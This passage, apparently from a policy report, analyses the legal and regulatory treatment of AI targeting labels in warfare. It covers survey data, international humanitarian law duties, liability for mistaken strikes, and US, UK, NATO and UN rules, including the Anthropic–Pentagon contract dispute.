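Public opinion also seems to vary with the likely consequence. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7.

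| Uses classed as non-lethal | Uses classed as lethal |
|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifying potential targets for air strikes |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, respondents found the non-lethal uses more appropriate on average, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself the least appropriate. Even so, its average fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

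Belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for the six uses together, followed by hawkish views on military force. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported the six uses overall almost as much as other people did, but they were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous one.

The survey does not show whether people would accept the major's two minutes. The questions about target identification and attack options did not mention error rates or how long a person would have to check, and none of the six concerned labelling a contact as friendly or hostile. Jungherr and colleagues also had to separate lethal from non-lethal uses, and they classed finding supply routes as non-lethal, although armies often bomb supply routes. Respondents could judge only the use described in the question, just as the people who surveyed the city for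 relief deliveries could judge only the use they knew about.

The results are evidence of what people find acceptable, and a majority can accept a practice that is wrong. The survey did not include Ukraine or other places with active fighting, where people have more reason to care whether a label is right. It also took place before the strike in Minab, so the answers cannot reflect anything people learned from it.

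## Legal duties and who answers for a wrong label

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. It has no special rule about labels, so those duties are the same whether a hostile label came from an algorithm, an analyst or a ten-year-old database entry. An attack on something wrongly labelled hostile is not automatically unlawful, because the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes. Its legality therefore depends in large part on what people did before they relied on the label.

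### What the law requires before an attack

Most of the duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949.

| Duty | Articles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2), 52(1) and (2) | Attack only fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (51(3)). |
| Verification | 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected. |
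| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | If in doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and presume that a building normally used by civilians is not in military use. |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. |
| Cancellation | 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. |

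A label most directly affects the duty to verify targets. The Protocol does not define "feasible", but when Britain joined in 1998 it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". An analyst who entered a wrong label years earlier is probably not one of them, even if nobody else knows how weak the evidence was. Article 57(1) adds a wider duty to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. That arguably includes keeping target records up to date, but the Protocol does not specify how often anyone must check them.

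A wrong label can easily defeat the rules on doubt. Article 52(3) requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that certain buildings, including schools, are civilian. But planners whose file lists a school as a naval facility have no reason to apply the presumption. If only the commander's actual doubts counted, a wrong label that left no doubt would remove the protection. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a stricter test in its 2003 *Galić* judgment on the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether the attacker, with the information available, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

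The proportionality rule gives little protection against a wrong label, because the estimate of civilian harm is based on the same label. The duty to cancel an attack helps only if someone notices the error in time, for example by seeing children on live drone video.

The treaty gives somewhat weaker protection to an airliner over the sea. Under Article 49(3), these rules mainly protect civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions", which the ICRC's commentary treats as slightly less than everything feasible.

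### States outside the Protocol

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, counts more than 170 states as parties to the Protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran, the three main parties to the 2026 war, are not among them, so the Protocol did not bind them. Customary law still bound them, because it consists of rules that states generally follow and accept as binding. A 2005 ICRC study found that these rules include distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets.

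States disagree more about how to treat people and objects whose status is in doubt. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* long denied that customary international law requires attackers to presume civilian status. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. That brings American guidance much closer to the Protocol, but it does not settle how good the information must be, so an old database entry could count. The Pentagon can also rewrite the manual by itself.

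Some parties to the Protocol have qualified the presumption too. Britain applies the rule on persons only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the information, and it does not accept that the rule overrides a commander's duty to protect his troops. On that reading, a crew facing a possible missile can lawfully act on weaker evidence than planners choosing a building to attack.

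### When a commander may rely on a label

Zhou and Greipl write in an article for the ICRC's blog that a system's output may inform a commander's legal judgement but not replace it. According to an article in The Cove, an Australian Army website, the ordinary reasonable commander test still applies. Under that test, courts judge a decision on the information reasonably available at the time.

A commander's responsibility depends heavily on what he knew about the label's reliability. In the invented radar example, only 16% of hostile labels were right. An officer who knew that and had time to look further but fired on the label alone could hardly claim he reasonably believed the contact was hostile. An officer who did not know the figure is in a better position only if he had no practical way to find it out. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that armed forces deploy these systems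 without transparent testing, which makes it harder to comply with the law. Commanders who rely on an untested system cannot show why they trusted it.

A commander must also consider what other information was available to check. The amount of data on a modern platform may raise the standard. If a recent satellite picture is two clicks away, failing to look at it is harder to defend than it was when someone had to order the picture and wait a week. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* argues that AI leaves the commander's duty of good faith in place but changes what people expect him to do to meet it, including how he sorts through the available information. It also warns that more information does not necessarily mean better compliance. No one can consult 179 data sources for each target, so a reasonable commander would start with the check most likely to expose a mistake.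 For a fixed site, that is often the date of the entry.

The answer can depend on how much time is available, even when the label is the same. Suppose a system's "hostile" labels were correct 78% of the time in tests.

- A ship has 40 seconds to respond to a track moving at missile speed, and nobody answers the radio. Firing is probably reasonable.
- The same symbol appears on a slow aircraft seven minutes away. Firing without looking at the civil flight schedule would be hard to justify.
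- The symbol marks a building that will still be there next week. Relying on the label alone would be unreasonable, because there is time for almost any check.

The law gives no percentage at which a label becomes good enough, and one figure probably could not fit all three cases. The law is also unsettled on how far commanders may rely on a shortage of time that their own headquarters created. What is "feasible" depends on the circumstances at the time, including any deadline. But if a headquarters could have moved the deadline with little military disadvantage, more checking was feasible for the headquarters, even if it was not for the officer who had to meet that deadline.

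Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026), by Khyati Singh, proposes stricter tests. The operator must be able to explain why the system recommends the target, have enough time for a real legal assessment, and remain free to reject even a high-confidence recommendation. These tests are not existing law, and the first may go too far, since commanders may lawfully act on a trusted scout's report without knowing how he reached every conclusion. Singh also asks operators to know a system's weaknesses, such as an inability to tell a man with a gun from a man with a shovel. That requirement is easier to defend, because operators who know the weaknesses will know what to check.

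### Mistaken attacks on one's own side

A label that leads a crew to shoot down an aircraft on its own side usually raises different legal questions. The Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and the rules on civilians do not protect friendly soldiers. Such cases are mainly matters of military discipline and safety, and of compensation between allies if another country's troops die. In April 2002 an American pilot, Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers who were training at night in Afghanistan and killed four of them. In 2004 the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him part of his pay.

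Armed forces often run a safety inquiry separately from a disciplinary one, so that crews will admit mistakes without fearing punishment. The safety findings may still matter to civilians, because commanders who know that a system has labelled friendly aircraft as missiles have less excuse for trusting it when an airliner is nearby.

### Does advisory software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The party must do this while studying, developing, acquiring or adopting it. Reviewers might discover before any strike that a classifier mistakes farm lorries for rocket launchers, and forbid its use in farmland. But the Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", and lawyers disagree about whether these terms cover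 software that only advises.

Software built into a weapon is the easiest case. The Netherlands and Switzerland accept that the review of a missile system should cover a targeting sensor acquired as a critical part of it. Buchan reasons similarly about Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, because identifying a rocket and intercepting it form one continuous process.

For software separate from any weapon, Buchan relies on the term "means of warfare", which he takes to include equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. He concludes that Lavender and Gospel qualify because they feed the targeting process, even though people make the final decisions. He excludes programs that map terrain or help ships navigate. Klonowska (2020), in *Article 36*, also argues for reviewing decision support, and Buchan reads her as saying that such systems need only count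 as "methods" to require review. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC uses "means" for decision support built into weapon platforms and "methods" for systems that influence how forces use weapons.

It is hard to decide where these broad readings should stop. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) would include systems that cause harm indirectly, through a chain of effects, but exclude cyber espionage that only collects information. Software that assigns identity labels falls between these, because it only describes something, but does so for people who may act on the description. The line Buchan draws also depends on how a system is used, so a survey of occupied buildings made for relief deliveries would not need a review until planners began using it to choose targets. Blanchard and Bruun observe that states and experts have yet to address the issue systematically. Zhou and Greipl's proposal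 would avoid this problem by having states consider reviewing all decision support involved in decisions to use force, at least as good practice.

Even with a settled definition, Article 36 would bind states that never joined the Protocol only if it reflects customary law. Assaad and Dorsey think it arguably does. Buchan is more doubtful, because fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel review weapons without accepting that they must. American policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", so classing Maven as a "means" of warfare would not by itself bring it under review. Buchan does find a narrower duty in the Geneva Conventions. In his view, their requirement to ensure respect for humanitarian law obliges states to check new weapons, means and methods before fielding them.

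It is also uncertain how much a review would catch. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could have passed one, because the problems came largely from how people used them. They want another review when a system's function changes, as Maven's did. Buchan agrees that a material change makes an existing system "new", but rejects continuous review. His test is harder to apply to a model that engineers retrain overnight, because the same program may then make different mistakes.

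Buchan also warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Without that explanation, reviewers may have to restrict the system to stable settings or require direct human control. They could ask whether a platform flags old records, but they could not check each entry that users will later load into it. Most states keep their reviews secret, so outsiders rarely learn whether reviewers asked about old records.

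### Who might answer for a wrong label

Suppose a database lists a school as a barracks. A program recommends it as a target, a reviewer accepts the recommendation, a commander approves the strike, and children die. Some legal action is possible against each of the people and institutions involved, but what a claimant or prosecutor must prove varies greatly.

| Who | Legal route | Mental element | Main obstacle |
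|---|---|---|---|
| Database owner | Discipline, or prosecution for aiding a war crime | Negligence for discipline; knowledge or purpose for aiding | The mistake came years before the attack |
| Developer | Civil claim for a faulty product, or prosecution for aiding | Often negligence or none for a civil claim; knowledge or purpose for aiding | Wartime immunity and secrecy |
| Reviewer | Discipline, or prosecution for attacking civilians | Negligence for discipline; intent, or in some courts recklessness, for the crime | Honest belief in the label |
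| Approving commander | The same routes, plus responsibility for subordinates' crimes | As for the reviewer; for subordinates' crimes, "knew or should have known" | Honest mistakes may leave no crime |
| State | Reparation under international law | No separate guilty intent, only a breach of duty | Often no court can hear the claim |

#### The database owner

The closest precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists. Planners meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency but got its location wrong, and the databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its old address. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought the aircrew should not be held responsible for being given the wrong target. It also considered criminal charges against senior leaders inappropriate, because officials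 of another agency, the CIA, had given them wrong information. The CIA later dismissed one officer and disciplined six others, so the people closest to the false label were punished by their employer rather than through criminal law.

#### The developer

After the Vincennes misidentified Iran Air 655 and shot it down, passengers' families sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis air defence system. A US federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). The law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities in wartime, and the court held that the weapons' makers owed no duty of care to people the armed forces targeted. Judges have since disagreed about how far contractors share this protection. A supplier can also argue that it delivered what the government specified or, as Palantir did over Minab, that it was not responsible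 for the data.

Criminal liability is less likely. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a person is liable for aiding a crime only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A programmer who carelessly leaves out a warning about old data does not have that purpose.

#### The reviewer and the commander

Attacking civilians is a war crime under the Court's statute only if the attacker does it intentionally. An honest belief that the school was a barracks normally defeats the charge, even if the belief was careless. The Yugoslavia tribunal also accepted recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and taking it anyway, but it excluded negligence. Under the tribunal's approach, an officer who approved an old record after seeing a warning would be much more exposed to conviction than one who saw no warning.

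Military law can punish lesser faults, such as negligent dereliction of duty, which is an offence for soldiers in the United States. But it is hard to convict a reviewer who followed the procedure, even if the procedure allowed only two minutes for the review. After the mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon decided that the errors did not justify punishing anyone.

A commander may also answer for crimes by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Court's statute, he is responsible if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures, and Article 86(2) of the Protocol contains a similar rule. But neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the Court, so it could try an American for the strike on Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case.

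#### The state

A claim against the state does not require finding a guilty individual. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and customary law has a similar rule. The claimant must still show a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target. If the forces took every feasible precaution and were still wrong, many lawyers would find no breach, and the victims would have no right to compensation.

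Claims of this kind sometimes lead to payment without a judgment. In 1989, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form to its jurisdiction. In national courts, foreign states usually have immunity for what their armed forces do in war.

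### Is there an accountability gap?

Many writers believe that these systems leave nobody to answer for a wrong strike. Responsible Statecraft makes the strongest version of this claim, that the entity that determines who dies cannot appear before a court or explain itself. Singh describes an "accountability void". Scharf and Bazzy argue more cautiously in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026) that existing frameworks make it hard to assign responsibility among programmers, procurement officers, operators, commanders and their superiors. The usual reply is that the law has always addressed people. Assaad and Dorsey insist that command responsibility persists whatever technology a force uses, and that nobody can outsource legal duties to software.

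The claim in Responsible Statecraft is too strong when applied to decision support, because a person approved the strike and a court could summon that person. But the reply also covers less than it seems to, because "command responsibility" has two meanings. One is the commander's duty to verify targets, which remains. The other is a criminal doctrine that makes commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. A subordinate who honestly believed a wrong label may have committed no crime, and then the doctrine would not make the commander liable.

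The gap in criminal punishment for honest mistakes is older than AI and partly deliberate, because states have not wanted to imprison soldiers for every error they make in war. The same gap existed in the Belgrade case, which involved little more than maps and databases.

Software may divide knowledge among people so that no one knows enough to be at fault. Blanchard and Bruun call this the problem of "many hands". Each person may behave reasonably while the organisation as a whole does not. State responsibility covers this in principle, because a claimant can add up the failures of everyone who worked for the state.

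Criminal liability is harder to judge when the error rate is known. If a commander approves 1,000 targets and is 99% sure of each, he can expect about ten to be wrong. Few lawyers would call that a crime, since an army that needed complete certainty could hardly fight. The officers' account of Lavender implies that their superiors accepted a list on which about one label in ten was wrong. The Court's statute treats a person as intending a consequence if he knows that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that civilian deaths were certain across the whole list. The defence would answer that each strike was aimed at a person who was probably a militant, and that no single civilian's death was certain. No court has settled the question, but investigators would have people to interview, because somebody reportedly measured the error and somebody approved the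 use of the list.

Singh also fears that the law will put the whole burden on the final operator, who could not realistically contest the machine. That is unlikely for serious crimes, because the operator's honest belief is a defence. It is more likely in military discipline, where an army could punish only the officer who pressed the button.

### Who could investigate in 2026

These routes work only if someone can establish where the label came from, who doubted it and what else was available. The United States became less able to do this before the war with Iran. On 13 May, the Pentagon's internal watchdog reported on a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. In February 2025 seven objectives were mostly complete and four partly complete, but the department had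 not fully achieved any by the deadline.

Slow hiring and weak oversight explain some of the delay. The steering committee did not establish which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and no meeting has been reported since. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises commands. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices acted as though he had. They lost or reassigned many of the staff, and the Army stopped funding a shared platform for civilian-harm data.

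That platform was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, with standard incident reports and stored data from across the armed forces. It was meant to help the center fulfil three of its nine legal purposes. Without it, investigators will find it harder to tell whether a wrong label was an isolated lapse or part of a series.

Other losses affect labels before a strike. The Army halted funding for instructors who taught "red teaming", in which an independent group challenges a plan, partly to prevent targets from being misidentified. The plan had also required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that intelligence and operations staff use for levels of certainty, but the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work did not meet the plan's intent. If the analyst and the planner understand "probable" differently, a later inquiry may be unable to establish whether anyone passed on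 a doubt. The report also called for common standards for positively identifying targets.

Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties, comply with it, and operate the center. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with the policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* uses stronger wording, describing the findings as violations of policy and law. The legal duties are to maintain staff and procedures, and breaching them would not make any particular strike unlawful. The report does not attribute a wrong target to the cuts.

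The Pentagon disputed parts of the report. Its policy chief did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance with the law. The Joint Staff said the department's components were still meeting their legal requirements, but the inspector general reported that it gave no further evidence for its objections. A spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that final decisions were pending and that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm and meeting its legal obligations.

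The center once had 40 civilian staff and had trained 212 people from combatant commands, intelligence agencies and other departments before the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026). In July Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to comply with the law. The Intercept, which reported the letter, also noted that Hegseth had fired the military's top lawyers. Their successors can still advise commanders, but advisers who saw the firings may be less willing to challenge a target their superiors want to strike.

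In May, the DoD Inspector General opened an evaluation of the targeting process at US Southern Command, which covers most of Latin America. The evaluation could show how that command checks its targets, but it does not include Central Command, whose forces struck the school in Minab.

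## Which official rules cover decision support

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate for classifiers and no minimum review time, but governments can set both in their own policies. Their most detailed policies so far cover weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and often do not apply to software that only labels or recommends.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. It binds the department and its armed forces. Its central rule, as quoted by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*, is that designers must allow commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads this as requiring people to decide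 how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander could meet the standard by studying an area and then sending in a weapon that picks its own targets there.

The directive covers software that labels targets only if the software is part of a weapon system. Under its definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but may identify possible targets, point them out or rank them. The identification software in a Patriot battery is therefore covered even when the crew fires manually. The directive does not apply when an analyst gets the same kind of label from Maven, because Maven is an intelligence and planning platform rather than a weapon system. When lawmakers proposed extending the directive to planning, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the proposal a "big change," according to Air & Space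 Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in operations. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days. Semi-autonomous weapons are normally exempt from the senior reviews, as are supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. Commentators usually take these defensive systems to include Aegis and Patriot, which the crews in the Vincennes and Patriot cases were using.

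On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a yearly review after that, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and no update appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. Members of Congress may know more, because the law entitles the defence committees to a briefing within 30 days of any change. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

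The memorandum also replaced a 2024 predecessor and its guidance. Under the Biden administration's framework of that year, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. This was one of the few American rules specifically about decision support. The 2026 memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and orders new governance policies for national security systems within the same 90 days. Those policies could restore a limit on casualty estimates, but the memorandum's general wording does not guarantee one.

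### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American targeting doctrine covers more than the directive does, because it applies to planned strikes regardless of how a target got onto the list. It is also less binding, because commanders should follow joint doctrine but may depart from it when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The document is unclassified but unpublished, and most of what outsiders know comes from a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

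The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on the output of AI that advises people without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects, timing and obedience to the law, whatever tool they use. The doctrine recognises a need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. Nothing in the passages that Bloomberg reported would tell the major with 30 files an hour how many is too many.

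The doctrine also suggests that AI could corroborate target data by comparing what several platforms have collected. This would help only if the platforms had observed the target independently rather than copying the same old entry.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The new chapter does not contradict this, because it is about the future. But the official was describing current practice, not a rule, and the Pentagon can change that practice without telling anyone, as it did with the doctrine.

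### What Congress has enacted and what it is still negotiating

One existing law, the 2026 defence act, covers decision support indirectly. It requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess every major system by January 2028. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it each year and it has gone beyond research and testing. Maven almost certainly qualifies, but a specialised targeting program with 50 users would not. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also point out that Congress set no performance thresholds, so the Pentagon will decide how well a system must perform.

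The House Armed Services Committee went further in its version of the bill for fiscal year 2027. That version would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The text lists operational planning, target development, the choice of weapons and engagement recommendations. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy, and would need procedures to identify the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end each use of force.

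This wording covers a program that recommends targets. It probably also covers a hostile symbol on a warship's display, since the symbol materially influences the decision to fire. It might not cover an entry that an analyst typed by hand, because that is not an AI-enabled system. It also might not cover a survey of empty buildings made for relief deliveries, because the survey was not intended to influence the use of force, even if planners later use it that way.

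The Senate version has more detailed rules for autonomous weapons and repeats the "appropriate levels of human judgment" standard. It does not settle whether the Pentagon could still waive its reviews.

None of this was law in early December. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a final text on 28 November, according to Huber (2026) in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain, partly because Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends, it lapses, and the targeting clause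 would need a new sponsor. Negotiators could also drop the clause from a compromise text that does pass.

### The United Nations talks

At a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted that treaty negotiations would not start at once. In October, 163 states had backed such negotiations in a General Assembly committee, but the convention works by consensus, so a few governments can block them.

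The mandate, as reported, concerns only lethal autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes these as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and the expert group's 2025 draft used a similar description. Software that recommends a building as a target to an officer does not fit this description, because the officer orders the strike. Oddly, the future instrument would cover a classifier installed in an autonomous weapon, as part of the weapon, but not the same classifier when it displays its output to a person on a screen. The experts could still propose something broader, but a group that needs consensus is unlikely to take on a second disputed subject.

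The General Assembly deals with other military uses of AI separately. In December 2024 it asked governments for their views on AI in the military domain, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The Red Cross submission that warned of a "human rubber stamp" was part of the response to that request. The Assembly later called for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Governments can raise decision support there, but the exchanges have no mandate to draft an instrument. The UN body that has such a mandate works on lethal autonomous weapons rather than on the labels that classification systems produce.

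### Voluntary declarations

Governments have been more willing to cover decision support in texts that do not bind them. Nearly 60 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and which covers military AI in general. Under the declaration, states should test their systems and train the people who use or approve them to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. These measures address the problem of a false hostile label more directly than the American directive's standard on human judgment does, but no one can enforce them.

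A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced its own declarations. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, supported the 2024 Seoul declaration, which calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Signing lets a government's parliament and allies hold it to the declaration, but it is hard to know whether any reviewers have been given more time as a result.

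### Britain and NATO

Britain's policy on military AI covers every kind of system, including those that produce labels and recommendations. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles, including human responsibility, reliability, and adequate understanding of a system by its users. In 2024 it issued Joint Service Publication 936, which turned the principles into internal instructions on assessing risks and assigning responsibility throughout a system's life. The instructions bind the ministry and the armed forces, but a person injured in a strike could not sue simply because staff had ignored them. Britain also opposes weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement.

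British plans will soon test that policy. The government's 2025 defence review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's autonomous targeting plans, and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot find out how often its hostile labels were wrong.

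NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, and in 2025 it acquired a version of Maven for its operations command. One principle is that AI should be understandable and traceable. Applied strictly, this would require each track on a shared display to include the source of its label. The principles are political commitments, and each ally decides how to put them into practice.

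### What a supplier can forbid

Suppliers can also set limits through their contracts. Anthropic, whose Claude models have run some of Maven's language tools, has special terms for military and intelligence customers. These exclude mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Neither exclusion would stop Claude from ranking targets or drafting legal justifications for a person who gives the order.

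In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the two exclusions. Talks failed, and in late February and early March Trump and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Todd Blanche, who headed the Justice Department, gave the government's argument in a statement reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company". Officials also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also accuses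 the government of punishing the company for its public views on AI safety.

The government made the designation under two laws, and the courts have split over them. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under one law as unlawful retaliation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record supporting the government's actions as "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority found it reasonable to treat the restrictions as a risk to military operations and saw no retaliation.

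Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer criticises that ruling in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), noting that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to push updates. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). As of early December, that was the latest reported step, and the designation remains in force.

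Accounts differ on what Anthropic's terms forbid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that they also forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks). A ban on battlefield management could cover much of decision support. But other accounts mention only two exclusions, and the military reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran even after talks collapsed. The full contract, which would settle the question, is not public.

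A supplier may know better than its customer where a model fails, so its warnings deserve attention. But its terms are a poor substitute for public rules, even for people who agree with Anthropic about autonomous weapons. The terms bind only customers who accept them, and an armed force that dislikes them can look for another supplier. Banning one type of use also doesn't give reviewers more time or better evidence in the uses the supplier allows.

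### Is existing law enough?

Those who think so can point out that the duty to verify a target already applies to every kind of label, and that software cannot take over a commander's responsibility. Russia has long made a similar argument in Geneva against a treaty on autonomous weapons. New rules can also do harm by delaying useful software. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI might reduce errors, for example by automatically checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps. Such a check might have found the Minab school's website. If approving a program like this took as long as approving a new weapon, civilians could die in the meantime.

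Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, thinks AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", but he expects the hard part to be loosening restrictions soon enough as the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules expire after one or two years, which would force it to review them.

Supporters of new rules argue first that the existing duties are too general. These duties require a commander to do what is feasible, but they do not clearly require anyone to measure a classifier's error rate beforehand, and lawyers disagree about whether advisory software needs a legal review at all. Clark adds that conventional planning has a check because many people with different expertise take part. When one program does much of their work, it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer.

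The American rules also create a perverse incentive. A weapon that attacks by itself usually needs two rounds of senior approval. A program manager can avoid both by having a person approve each target, even if that person has no time to reject any.

The better argument for new rules is that someone should have to show, before a strike, that a label is good enough for how a commander will use it. A treaty that only repeated the duty to verify targets would add little. Most of the proposals and policies here would require such a showing only for AI, so they might not have covered the old database entry behind the Minab strike.

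The table shows the position in early December 2026 for outputs that AI produces.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Identity label | Target recommendation | Autonomous attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes, usually with two senior reviews |
| US targeting doctrine, April 2026 | American forces, with room for exceptions | Yes, if it supports a planned strike | Yes, with a warning about over-reliance | Discussed as a future possibility |
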